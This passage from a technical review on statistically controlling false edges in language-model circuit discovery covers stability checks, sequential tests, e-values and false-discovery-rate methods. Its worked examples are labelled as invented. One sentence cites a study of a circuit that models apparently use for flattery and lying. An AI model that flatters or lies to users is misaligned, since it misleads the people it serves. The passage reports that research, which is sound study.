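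Equally accurate circuits do not necessarily share a mechanism. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on whether they got an example right in 78–93% of cases. But these circuits had average accuracies of 88–96%, so they would agree on about 79–92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. Mahale corrected for this in a separate set of circuits using Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect agreement) and found a value of only 0.015. The two results do not contradict each other, because Mahale's circuits came from very different settings, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used the same search settings for all circuits from a given model.

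Moving internal values between runs gave stronger evidence for a common mechanism. When the researchers inserted values from a prompt in one band into a run on a prompt from another, the four larger models gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. This supports the view that the models use the same computation across bands, but only for a simple copying task.

*CircuitSteer* uses circuits to construct vectors that change a model's behaviour. Its two samples gave circuits with different edges but nearly the same vectors (cosine similarity 0.90–0.97), so the circuits were equivalent in a more practical sense. The difference in edges hardly matters to someone who only wants the vector, but it does matter to someone who claims that each edge is important.

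### What an unstable edge can be

Low overlap is not a measure of how many edges are false. In the invented search from the first section, 48 of the 80 reported edges were false. If someone repeated it on fresh prompts and the tests were independent, the two searches would report about 132 distinct edges and share about 28 of them, an overlap of 0.21.

Now suppose that 100 edges have a true effect of 0.05, well above the tolerance of 0.02, and that all other edges are too weak ever to pass. With 100 prompt pairs and the usual standard deviation of 0.2, each real edge passes 44% of the time. Two searches would each report about 44 edges and have about 19 in common, an overlap of 0.28. The searches disagree almost as much as before even though every edge they report is real, because each has too little statistical power to find all 100.

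Redundancy can also change which circuit is found, because ACDC may keep one of two interchangeable edges with the first sample of prompts and the other with the second. Méloux and colleagues treat instability as consistent with several equally valid circuits, but not as proof that they exist, because limited data can also cause it.

These explanations call for different follow-up experiments. Testing on more prompts should show whether a weak edge belongs in the circuit, and patching two edges at the same time can reveal that one replaces the other. If an edge was a chance finding, its estimated effect should fall below the tolerance as the number of prompts grows.

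A stable edge can also be false. Suppose attribution patching gives an edge a score of 0.10, although actually patching it changes nothing. The error recurs with every new sample of prompts, so the edge appears in every circuit. A corruption that disrupts something besides the intended information can cause the same problem if the researcher uses it in every repetition.

Another weakness of bootstrap samples is that they all reuse the original prompts. About one in 160 edges whose true average is exactly at the tolerance will average 0.07 or more over the original 100 pairs. If such an edge averages 0.07, the bootstrap averages scatter around that value, and roughly 80% of them clear the cut-off of 0.053. On fresh prompts, the same edge would clear it only 5% of the time.

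### What repetition implies about stopping on the results

None of these studies measured how much optional stopping raises the error rate. That would require comparing a fixed search with one that stops based on its results, in a setting where the false edges are known. The repetition studies can only show where a flexible search could go wrong.

Rerunning a search until the result looks right helps only if the results vary. In GPT-2 small, the search found the same circuit for subject–verb agreement on every bootstrap dataset, so further resampling would not have given a researcher any alternatives. In the largest Pythia model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three searches on the same band, so each new search would find many new edges. Some of the unstable edges probably lie near the cut-off, where repeated looks raise the error rate most, but others may be interchangeable, and overlap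 figures don't show which are which.

Changing the search settings gives researchers even more circuits to choose from. Of Mahale's 7,561 circuits, 48% attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers and 44% mainly to late layers. Someone who picked three of these at random would have an 86% chance of getting at least one early-layer circuit and an 82% chance of getting at least one late-layer circuit. A researcher who expected either answer could therefore usually find it within three attempts, and could confirm that belief by stopping there. These figures don't measure how many edges in the chosen circuit are false.

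### Methods that guarantee some form of stability

To control the false discovery rate, a method needs to limit how often it includes unimportant edges. Several recent methods offer guarantees, but about other properties of circuits.

To address the choice of pruning thresholds, *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) computes one graph of attribution scores for a prompt, prunes it with several combinations of thresholds and keeps only the edges that remain under every combination. The combinations must not produce nested circuits. If each circuit contained the next smaller one, the edges common to all of them would just be the smallest circuit.

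On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the resulting circuits were about 40 times smaller than the set of all edges that survived at least once. Parekh also copied the values of the circuit's nodes from one prompt into another and measured how far the output moved towards the first prompt's answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for nodes with similar attribution scores. This is good evidence that the circuit as a whole matters, but the experiment did not test each edge.

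*CIRCUS* guarantees only that every reported edge survived all the chosen thresholds. The thresholds are all applied to the same attribution scores, so an edge with a misleadingly high score can survive them all. *CIRCUS* adapts stability selection, a statistical method that resamples the data, but it varies the thresholds instead. Parekh states that it therefore has no formal guarantee on the false discovery rate.

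Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do resample the data. Their method randomly deletes prompts, runs the search on what is left and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps an edge if the search selects it in more than a set share of the runs, τ. (This τ is a share of runs, unlike ACDC's threshold.) The guarantee covers every dataset that a researcher could make from the original by adding, removing or replacing up to r prompts, where

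r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

and p is the probability of deleting each prompt.

For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues used τ = 0.90 and p = 0.95, which gives r = 9. An edited prompt can affect a run only if the run doesn't delete it. A run deletes all nine edited prompts with probability 0.95⁹, or 63%, so the edits can change at most 37% of the runs. An edge that the search selected in more than 90% of the original runs would therefore still be selected in more than half of the runs on the edited dataset.

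According to the theorem, the decision to certify the edge stays the same, but the proof shows something slightly weaker, only that a majority of runs would still select the edge. The share of runs selecting it could fall below 90%, in which case the method would leave the edge undecided.

A larger radius also requires more deletion. For Greater-Than, Anani and colleagues reached a radius of 50 on a dataset of 100 prompts, which allows half of them to be replaced, but each run kept only one prompt on average. The certified circuits still matched the best accuracy of the ordinary circuits on the three language tasks, with 38–75% fewer edges.

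Anani and colleagues control the family-wise error rate with a Bonferroni correction across all components, so that with 99.9% confidence none of the certified decisions is wrong. For an included edge, however, they reject the null hypothesis that the search would select it in at most a share τ of runs. The error rate therefore covers mistakes about the search's behaviour, not mistakes about μ_e. An edge with a consistently misleading attribution score can easily pass this test even if its patching effect is zero.

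*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces sampling with mathematical proof. Its basic algorithm resembles ACDC but removes a component only if a verification program proves that the remaining circuit's output stays within a tolerance of the full model's. The proof covers every input in a continuous region, such as all slightly altered versions of a set of images. A related guarantee covers every value the removed components could take as the input varies over such a region.

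In tests on small image-recognition networks, circuits from an ordinary search that checked only sampled inputs stayed within the tolerance over the entire region in 9.5–46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. The verified circuits did so in every case and were only slightly larger. But verification raised the average search time for one set of networks from 0.23 seconds to about 50 minutes, and current verification programs cannot handle the largest models.

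Within its region, this is a stronger guarantee of sufficiency than any average over sampled prompts. But it does not limit the number of unimportant components in the circuit. Verification programs often use approximations to save time, so a component may remain because the program could not prove that removing it was safe. Hadad and colleagues also describe a toy circuit in which two components compute the same value and cancel each other out. Removing either one breaks the circuit, so each looks essential when tested alone, but removing both leaves the answer unchanged.

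## How can one edge be tested while the results are being watched?

Repeated looks raise the error rate only because the researcher uses a threshold designed for a single look. Since the 1940s, statisticians have developed thresholds that allow for repeated looks.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, introduced in 1945, compares two exact hypotheses after every observation. Suppose we call a prompt pair a hit if patching the edge lowers the logit difference by more than the tolerance. The null hypothesis is that half of all pairs are hits, and the alternative is that 60% are.

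The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the results so far under the alternative hypothesis, divided by their probability under the null hypothesis. It starts at 1. Each hit multiplies it by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each miss by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. To limit both kinds of error to 5%, the search keeps the edge if the ratio reaches 20, drops it if the ratio falls to 0.05, and otherwise patches another pair. If every pair were a hit, the test would end after 17 pairs.

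Ramdas and Wang simulated the same test with a coin. The best fixed-sample test with these error rates needs 280 tosses. Wald's test needed 138 on average when the null hypothesis was true and 139 when the alternative was. For a coin between the two hypotheses, with 55% heads, it needed 235 on average. There is no upper limit on the number of tosses in a single run.

The main drawback for circuit searches is that both hypotheses must give exact probabilities, which a null hypothesis about an average effect does not.

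### Planned looks

Researchers usually analyse clinical trial data a few times, at planned points. *Group-sequential designs* divide the 5% error rate among these analyses. Stuart Pocock's 1977 design uses the same cut-off each time, while Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 design starts with a strict cut-off and leaves most of the error rate for the final analysis.

The table applies both designs to an edge tested after 100 and 200 prompt pairs, with the usual tolerance of 0.02 and standard deviation of 0.2. The last two columns assume that the edge's true effect equals the tolerance.

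| Design | Average needed at 100 pairs | Average needed at 200 pairs | False passes at first look | False passes added at second look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.053 | 0.043 | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Pocock | 0.058 | 0.047 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.067 | 0.044 | 0.9% | 4.1% |

O'Brien and Fleming's design makes the test hard to pass at early looks, but the final test is almost as easy to pass as an uncorrected one. Pocock's design suits a search meant to stop testing most strong edges at the first look. In 1983, Gordon Lan and David DeMets made such designs more flexible by fixing how much of the false-positive budget can be used by each point in the trial, so the timing of the looks can change.

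A researcher can stop early for any reason without raising the error rate, but can't add looks once the budget is used up. *Adaptive designs* relax this restriction. Suppose the first look gives an average of 0.05, which is below Pocock's cut-off. If the edge is exactly at the tolerance, it now has a 12.5% chance of passing at the second look. The researcher may replace that look with any test on new prompts, whether 50 pairs or 500, as long as its false-pass rate is at most 12.5%.

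### Betting against the null hypothesis

An *e-value* is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It is like the payout from a bet that costs 1. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet is at best fair, so a payout of 20 or more can occur at most 5% of the time. If payouts that large were more frequent, the average would be above 1. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) gives the equivalent threshold of 40 for a 2.5% test.

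An ordinary 5% test is also an e-value, equal to 20 if the test rejects and 0 if it doesn't. Koning (2026), in *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing*, therefore argues that an e-value of 10 should mean rejection at the 10% level. Koning objects to Harold Jeffreys's rule of thumb, cited by Ramdas and Wang, that an e-value of 3.16 is comparable to rejection at the 5% level. Koning would treat it as rejection at about the 32% level, which is weak evidence for an edge.

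To test an edge repeatedly, the researcher starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each new prompt pair, carrying the capital over from one bet to the next. If no bet is better than fair under the null hypothesis, the capital is an *e-process*, which means that it is an e-value at whatever moment the researcher stops. *Ville's inequality* then limits how often the capital M_n can ever become large:

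P(M_n ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α.

The proof starts with a researcher who stops when the capital reaches 20, or after N pairs if it never does. Since no bet is better than fair, the expected capital at the end is at most 1. Let q be the probability of reaching 20. Those cases contribute at least 20q to the expected capital, and the other cases contribute at least zero because the capital is never negative. So 20q ≤ 1, and q is at most 5%. This holds for every N, so it also holds for a researcher who sets no limit on the number of pairs.

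The researcher therefore doesn't need to decide in advance when to check the results, or explain why the search stopped. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020) prove in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* that a 5% limit on the chance of *ever* making a false claim is equivalent to a 5% limit on the chance of making one when the search stops, if the second limit holds for every possible stopping rule.

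*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) shows that researchers can translate any adaptive design into e-values and back. In the example above, the remaining false-pass rate of 12.5%, divided by the original 5%, gives an e-value of 2.5. The two approaches differ mainly in emphasis. Adaptive designs are meant to use the whole 5%, which gives them more power, while e-values usually leave some of it unused so that a later researcher can continue the test.

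### One edge, step by step

No published circuit-search method appears to test edges with e-values, so this example is invented. It uses the betting method that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020) for averages of measurements with known limits.

Let X_i be the absolute change in the probability of the right name when we patch the edge on prompt pair i. This is always between 0 and 1. The null hypothesis is that, whatever the earlier results, the expected value of the next X_i is at most δ = 0.1. After n pairs, the capital is

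M_n = (1 + λ(X_1 − δ)) · (1 + λ(X_2 − δ)) · … · (1 + λ(X_n − δ)),

where λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 2, an effect of 0.1 leaves the capital unchanged, an effect of 0.3 increases it by 40%, and an effect of 0 reduces it by 20%. Under the null hypothesis, the expected value of each factor is at most 1. This is true for every distribution of effects that satisfies the null hypothesis, so the method avoids the problem with Bayes factors described earlier.

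If every effect is 0.3, the capital grows to 1.4, 1.96, 2.74 and so on, and passes 20 after nine pairs. A Bonferroni correction for 32,000 edges would raise the threshold from 20 to 640,000. Because the capital grows exponentially, it reaches this higher threshold after only 40 pairs. The next table compares this edge with two whose effects vary but have the same average.

| Effects on successive pairs | Factors | Pairs to reach 20 | Pairs to reach 640,000 |
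|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | 1.4 | 9 | 40 |
| Alternately 0 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 2.0 | 14 | 58 |
| In every ten pairs, seven effects of 0, then three of 1 | 0.8 and 2.8 | 20 | 90 |

Variation slows the growth because gains and losses multiply. Two gains of 40% turn 1 into 1.96, while a loss of 20% followed by a gain of 100% turns it into only 1.6, although the average effect is 40% in both cases.

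Larger bets speed up the test for some edges but can make it miss others. With λ = 9, the capital for an edge that always has an effect of 0.3 passes 20 after three pairs. But for the edge that alternates between 0 and 0.6, each 0 removes 90% of the capital, and each 0.6 multiplies what is left by only 5.5. The capital shrinks by 45% every two pairs, so the search would almost certainly miss this important edge. A bad choice of λ reduces power but doesn't increase false inclusions, as long as λ stays between 0 and 10 so that the capital can't become negative.

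The researcher can also change λ during the test, as long as each bet depends only on earlier results. Ramdas and Wang describe a rule that always uses the λ that would have made the capital grow fastest so far. If the effects are independent draws from one distribution, the capital's growth rate approaches that of the best constant λ.

If the computing budget runs out when the capital is 12, another researcher can continue with new prompts and needs to increase the capital by only two thirds to reach 20. If the capital reaches 30 and then drops to 12, the rejection at the 5% level still stands, because Ville's inequality covers the highest value reached. But the e-value at the end is 12, not 30. This matters because *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) combines e-values from the moment of stopping to control the false discovery rate, as the next section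 explains.

### Removing an edge, or leaving it undecided

To remove an edge with a known error rate, the researcher bets against the opposite null hypothesis, that its average effect is *at least* 0.1. The factors become

1 − λ(X_i − δ),

and λ must be below 1/(1 − δ), or about 1.11. With λ = 1, an effect of 0 increases the capital by 10%. An edge that never has any effect can therefore be removed after 32 pairs, and one with a constant effect of 0.05 after 62.

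In this example, removing an edge with no effect takes longer than confirming one with an effect of 0.3, because zero is only 0.1 below the tolerance, while 0.3 is 0.2 above it.

Both tests can run on the same patching results, each with a threshold of 20. The 5% doesn't need to be divided between them, because only one kind of mistake is possible for any given edge. That mistake is removing the edge if its true effect is above the tolerance, and keeping it otherwise.

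If neither capital reaches 20 before the budget runs out, the edge stays undecided. An edge exactly at the tolerance will remain undecided at least 90% of the time, however long the search continues. ACDC has no undecided category because it must either cut an edge or put it back. A search with three outcomes could leave undecided edges in the circuit when measuring faithfulness, without labeling them as important.

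### Reporting the size of the effect

Readers will also want to know how large the effect is. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes the researcher chose the sample size in advance. A 95% *confidence sequence* gives an interval after every prompt pair, and with probability at least 95%, all of these intervals contain the true average.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas construct such an interval by testing every possible average at once. For each possible average, they split the initial capital between a bet that the true average is higher and a bet that it is lower. The interval contains the possible averages that these bets have not yet rejected.

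For normally distributed effects with a known standard deviation σ, Ramdas and colleagues give an explicit formula. The interval extends on each side of the sample average by

σ · √( (1 + 1/n) · log((n + 1)/α²) / n ).

With σ = 0.2 and α = 0.05, this gives the following widths.

| Prompt pairs | Ordinary interval, each side | Confidence sequence, each side |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.039 | 0.065 |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 0.023 |
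| 10,000 | 0.0039 | 0.0078 |

If an edge has an average effect of 0.10 after 100 pairs, the researcher can report a range from 0.035 to 0.165, even if they stopped because the average looked impressive. The estimate of 0.10 may still be too high because of the winner's curse. The 95% guarantee holds across all tested edges, so coverage may be lower among the edges that a search reports.

### How circuit data can break the guarantee

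All these guarantees hold only if the bets are no better than fair when the null hypothesis is true and the capital never becomes negative. Common ways of measuring effects and choosing prompts can violate both conditions.

#### Measures without limits

The logit difference has no fixed upper or lower limit. The KL divergence has no upper limit, but it is never negative. If we measure an edge's effect by the KL divergence between the full model's predictions before and after patching, we can still use the betting test to *include* an edge, because a very large effect only increases the capital. But the test to *remove* an edge fails, because one sufficiently large effect would make the capital negative.

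Clipping the effects, for example by counting every value above 1 as 1, is one remedy, but it changes the quantity being tested. Suppose an edge has a divergence of 6 on 2% of prompt pairs and 0 on the rest. Its average effect is 0.12, which is above the tolerance of 0.1, but its clipped average is only 0.02. A removal test on clipped values would probably drop this edge. An inclusion test would remain valid because clipping large values cannot raise the average.

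Clipping negative values has the opposite problem. If patching lowers the logit difference by 0.5 on 90% of pairs and raises it by 5 on the other 10%, the average drop is −0.05. Clipping each pair's drop at −1 changes the average to 0.35, so an edge that hurts performance on average appears to help.

Changes in probability are always between −1 and 1, so they need no clipping. But allowing for negative values reduces the largest permitted bet from just under 10 to about 0.9 in our example. An edge with a constant effect of 0.3 then needs 19 pairs instead of 9.

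A *sign test* needs no limits because it records only whether each effect exceeds the tolerance. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas describe a betting version, which with λ = 0.4 produces the factors of 1.2 and 0.8 from the example of Wald's test. It tests whether the effect exceeds the tolerance on more than half of all pairs. An edge with a large effect on only 30% of prompts would fail, although its average effect might be well above the tolerance.

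#### Prompts that are not fresh

If a search goes through its 1,000 prompts again, the capital keeps growing without any new evidence. An edge that passed by luck on the first run will look even stronger on the second.

A similar problem arises if the researcher chose the edge because it ranked highly on the same prompts. The test should then start on new prompts with a capital of 1. The researcher can still use the old prompts to choose λ.

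Some researchers may want to know only the average effect over a fixed pool of prompts. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas adapt the bets to this case by updating the null hypothesis after each draw. Suppose a pool of 100 pairs has an average effect of exactly 0.1, and the first 50 pairs average 0.15. The other 50 must then average 0.05, so the next bet should use 0.05 in place of 0.1. This test can finish sooner, but its conclusion applies only to the pool.

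#### Templates

Suppose an edge has an effect of 0.3 on a quarter of the templates and none on the others. Its average effect is 0.075, so it should not pass. If a script works through the templates one at a time in random order, it has a 25% chance of starting with one where the edge has an effect. If it does, the capital passes 20 after nine prompts, and the search wrongly keeps the edge. Choosing a template at random for each prompt solves this, as long as the claim is only about those templates.

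A claim about other phrasings requires a random sample of templates and one bet per template on its average effect. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well vision-language models read price charts, takes this approach with groups of related test items. Testing circuits this way would take many templates. The MIB benchmark has 43 templates for indirect objects, and even an edge with a constant effect of 0.3 would need 40 of them to reach the threshold of 640,000.

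#### Gradient estimates

Betting on attribution scores tests an edge's average score, not its patching effect. If the average score is misleadingly high, the edge's capital will still grow without limit.

A safer approach would be to use attribution scores to select edges and choose bets, but real patching to update the capital. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a way to combine the two. To estimate a model's accuracy, it starts with a predicted score for every question in a fixed pool, then corrects the average prediction using real answers to sampled questions. In the simplest case, where every question is equally likely to be sampled, each observation becomes

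average prediction + (real result − prediction for that question).

The expected value is the model's true accuracy on the pool even if the predictions are poor. In a circuit search, attribution scores could serve as the predictions and real patches as the results. Accurate scores would speed up the test by making the observations vary less. Inaccurate scores could slow it down, but the test would still be valid if the bets allow for the wider range of possible values.

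### The cost in prompts

Suppose an edge's true effect is 0.07, the tolerance is 0.02, and the standard deviation is 0.2. A single test at the 5% level needs 99 prompt pairs to detect the effect 80% of the time. The table compares this test with a sequence of bets designed for an effect of exactly this size, assuming normally distributed effects.

| Procedure | Maximum pairs | Average pairs used | Power |
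|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | 99 | 99 | 80% |
| A bet on every pair | 99 | about 72 | about 63% |
| A bet on every pair | 144 | about 84 | 80% |
| A bet on every pair | no limit | about 100 | 100% |

With the same maximum number of pairs, the betting test has less power because the single test applies its full allowed false-positive rate to the result after 99 pairs. To match the single test's power, the betting test needs a higher maximum, but it uses about 15% fewer pairs on average. In practice, the researcher won't know the true effect or its variation in advance, and less suitable bets will need more pairs.

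Most edges in a network are probably unimportant, so the total number of pairs needed depends mainly on how quickly the search drops them. Dropping an edge early can't cause a false inclusion. If the search drops an edge when its capital falls to 0.05, an edge with no effect takes about 55 pairs on average. Capital that low is good evidence that the edge's effect is below 0.07, the value for which we designed the bets, but doesn't show that it is below the tolerance of 0.02.

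Betting compares better with the single test when the threshold is stricter. With a Bonferroni correction for 32,000 edges, the single test needs about 485 pairs for 80% power. The betting test, with no maximum number of pairs, reaches a capital of 640,000 after about 430 pairs on average.

Researchers have already tried sequential stopping to evaluate whole models. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied Pocock's method to a public leaderboard of 206 vision-language models. Estimating a model's score to within 2.5 percentage points took 80% fewer examples than the full benchmark of about 14,400.

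They also compared 1,000 pairs of models from the top 50. When two models differed by more than 2 points, the method usually saved at least 60% of the examples. Differences below 1.2 points typically required the whole benchmark. But if they decided in advance that differences within 2 points didn't matter, they could often stop early and declare the two models equivalent. Declaring equivalence corresponds to removing an edge, and we expect the same pattern in a circuit search, with most of the computation going to edges near the tolerance.

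The sequential method distinguished 76% of the pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples, but it could continue to the end of the benchmark when necessary. Arviv and colleagues note that their fixed-sample test has more power per example. They didn't correct for making many comparisons, but a search over tens of thousands of edges would have to.

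## How can the error rate of the whole search be controlled?

A Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false edge, but it makes weak edges hard to detect. Researchers who can accept a few false edges can control the false discovery rate instead.

### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published the standard method in 1995. For m tested edges and a target rate α, it works as follows.

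1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the second smallest with 2α/m, and in general the i-th smallest with iα/m.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is within its limit. Report that edge and every edge before it.

The limits rise because a longer list can contain more false edges without exceeding the target share. If 1,000 edges were all exactly at the tolerance, about one would have a p-value below 0.001. A 10% target allows one false edge in a list of ten, so the tenth-smallest p-value may be as high as 0.001.

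The guarantee holds if the p-values are independent. It also holds under a kind of positive dependence called PRDS, as *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains. Roughly, PRDS means that a high p-value for one unimportant edge never makes low p-values for other edges more likely.

Edges tested on the same prompts are not independent. Each edge's effect on a prompt pair is m(x) − m_e(x, x′), and m(x) is the same for every edge. If the sample contains many sentences on which the model is unusually confident, many edges will look strong together. Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the false discovery rate under this kind of positive dependence. But if two heads contribute to the same task, one may contribute more on the prompts where the other contributes less. Their measured effects then move in opposite directions, which can violate the positive dependence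 condition.

In 2001, Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proved that the procedure works under any dependence if the researcher first divides α by

c(m) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m,

which is about log m + 0.58. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, c(m) is 11, so a 10% target becomes 0.9%.

The sum c(m) comes from a worst case. If a search reports r edges, each false edge adds 1/r to the share of false discoveries. Benjamini–Hochberg reports an edge with p-value P only if r is at least mP/α. The worst dependence would always give the smallest r that allows a false edge to be reported, so that the edge adds as much as possible. For an edge at the tolerance, this smallest r is 1 with probability α/m, 2 with probability α/m, and so on up to m. The edge therefore adds at most (α/m) · c(m) on average, and m such edges add at most α · c(m). *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*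 (2022) collects short proofs of this result and the others used here.

The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction applies in full even though real searches are unlikely to come close to the worst case it guards against. Patra and Jha simulated studies with 20 outcomes, 3 of which had real effects, and set a 5% target for the false discovery rate (FDR). Benjamini–Hochberg found 1.54 of the 3 effects on average, with an FDR of 4.2%, while Benjamini–Yekutieli found only 1.02, with an FDR of 1.2%.

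The next table uses the invented search again, with 1,000 edges, of which 40 matter and 960 are exactly at the tolerance. The figures are approximate averages, assuming the tests are independent.

| Procedure | Real edges found | False edges | Real edges, four times the prompts | False edges, four times the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, 5% per test | 32 | 48 | 40 | 48 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% | 12 | 1 | 40 | 4 |
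| Benjamini–Yekutieli, 10% | 3 | under 0.1 | 38 | 0.5 |
| Bonferroni, 10% | 4 | 0.1 | 36 | 0.1 |

With few prompts, any correction misses most of the real edges. With four times as many prompts, Benjamini–Hochberg finds nearly all of them, and the stricter methods miss few. Benjamini–Yekutieli does worse than Bonferroni with few prompts because its limits are lower than Bonferroni's until the list has at least c(m) edges, here about 7.5.

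### What circuit papers use these corrections for

Researchers in neighbouring fields do apply the corrections to edges. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* uses Benjamini–Yekutieli at the 10% level for its 6,320 possible connections between neurons, which makes the strictest p-value threshold about 0.0000017. The researchers chose 10% instead of 5% partly because they also compared their results with independent maps of the neurons' wiring, which false connections should not match. In causal discovery, most implementations make no correction, but *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* lists several algorithms that control the FDR of the edges in a graph.

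Papers on language-model circuits apply these corrections to hypotheses other than whether a particular edge belongs in the circuit. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which studies a circuit that models seem to use for both flattery and lying, applies Benjamini–Hochberg to 18 tests of whether an intervention changes a model's behaviour. The tests cover three kinds of intervention on six models, and 14 results stayed significant at the 5% level. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* corrects its comparisons between finished circuits.

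Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, come closer to controlling the error rate of the whole search. Their method, ACC++, traces the signals that make an attention head attend to a particular token, and each signal is an edge in the resulting circuit. The researchers had a language model write a short description of each signal, then tested whether a language-model judge accepted the description more often for texts where the signal was strong than for random texts. They held the false discovery rate at 5%, where a false discovery is a description that passes the test but fits no better than chance. In GPT-2 small, 63% of 13,406 signals passed, compared with 31% of 22,223 in the larger Gemma-2 2B. The 5% limit does not cover unimportant edges, because ACC++ selects edges with a threshold on attention rather than a statistical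 test.

### The same procedure with e-values

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced a version called *e-BH*. It sorts K e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least

K / (kα).

It then reports the top k edges. Suppose a search tests ten edges with a 10% target.

| Rank | E-value | Needed to report this many edges |
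|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 100 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 40 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 12 | 25 |
| 5 to 10 | below 1 | 20 down to 10 |

The procedure reports three edges. A separate threshold of 10 for each edge would accept four, but that threshold only limits the error rate of each test to 10%. A Bonferroni correction would require an e-value of 100 and accept one edge. With e-BH, an edge can also pass with an e-value below the threshold for its own rank. If the second e-value were 45, below its threshold of 50, e-BH would still report three edges because the third e-value is above its threshold of 33.3.

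In a real network, e-BH can substantially reduce the number of prompt pairs needed compared with Bonferroni. In the previous section, an edge with a constant effect of 0.3 needed 40 prompt pairs to reach the Bonferroni threshold of 640,000. If e-BH reports 100 edges, the threshold falls to 6,400, which the same edge reaches after 27 pairs.

Unlike Benjamini–Hochberg, e-BH needs no correction for dependence. *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) outlines the proof. If e-BH reports r edges, each of them has an e-value E of at least K/(rα), so 1/r is at most αE/K. Each false edge adds 1/r to the share of false discoveries, and that share is therefore at most

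(α/K) · (sum of the e-values of all unimportant edges).

Each of these e-values has an expected value of at most 1, and there are at most K of them, so the expected share is at most α. This holds even if the e-values are dependent, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* points out that the argument works for any set of S edges whose e-values are all at least K/(Sα), and nothing similar holds for p-values. This matters for circuits because a researcher may want to discard edges that are not on a path from input to output. In the example, suppose the edge with the e-value of 150 is not on such a path. Without it, the other two edges would each need 50, and one has only 40. The edge with 60 would need 100 to be reported alone, so the researcher could not report either edge without the first.

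This robustness comes with lower power when good p-values are available. A standard way to convert a p-value into an e-value is E = κp^(κ−1), with κ fixed in advance between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.001 becomes an e-value of about 16. Benjamini–Hochberg is equivalent to running e-BH on 1/p, which is 1,000 for the same p-value. *Closed e-BH*, an improved version from 2025, reports every edge that e-BH does and sometimes more.

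Attribution scores could recover some of the lost power. A researcher may multiply the e-values by weights chosen beforehand, as long as the weights average at most 1. For example, scores from separate prompts could determine which quarter of the edges gets a weight of 3, while the others get 1/3. Testing only the top 500 edges would lower every threshold for GPT-2 small by a factor of 65, but the search would miss any important edge outside the 500. *Active Hypothesis Testing under Computational Budgets* (2025) also combines statistics that take little compute with tests that take much more. In that setting, Benjamini–Hochberg needs extra conditions because all the resulting p-values depend on the same low-compute statistics, but e-BH needs none.

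Researchers who need every edge to be real can also use e-values to control the family-wise error rate. *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* (Hartog and Lei, 2026) analyses a method called *e-Holm*, which reports an edge only if averaging its e-value with those of any group of other edges always gives at least 1/α. In the ten-edge example, e-Holm reports only the edge with an e-value of 150. An e-value of 60 fails because averaging it with the six smallest gives less than 10. An e-value of 70 would have been enough, whereas Bonferroni requires 100. In a sequential search, the guarantee covers all times together, so the researcher can keep an edge that has passed once even if its evidence later weakens.

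### When one decision stops every test

A script might stop all its tests when the computing budget runs out, or as soon as it has found 100 edges. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) shows that stopping this way can break the FDR guarantee. The capital from betting on an edge is an e-value if the decision to stop depends only on that edge's own results. If the decision also depends on other edges' results, those results could contain information about the edge's next result.

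Their counterexample uses a fair coin. A gambler starts with a capital of 1, which is multiplied by 1.5 on heads and by 0.5 on tails. A second gambler bets on the same tosses but sees each one a step earlier. After the first toss, the first gambler bets again only if the next toss is heads in the second gambler's record. The final capital is equally likely to be 2.25, 1.5, 0.75 or 0.5. Its average is 1.25, so it is no longer an e-value.

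A circuit search could make this mistake if it tested edges at different speeds on a shared list of prompt pairs. Suppose it has patched edge A on the first 100 pairs and edge B on the first 200, and the two effects tend to rise and fall together. B's results on pairs 101 to 200 then help to predict A's. If the script continues testing A only when B did well on those pairs, it makes the same mistake as the gambler.

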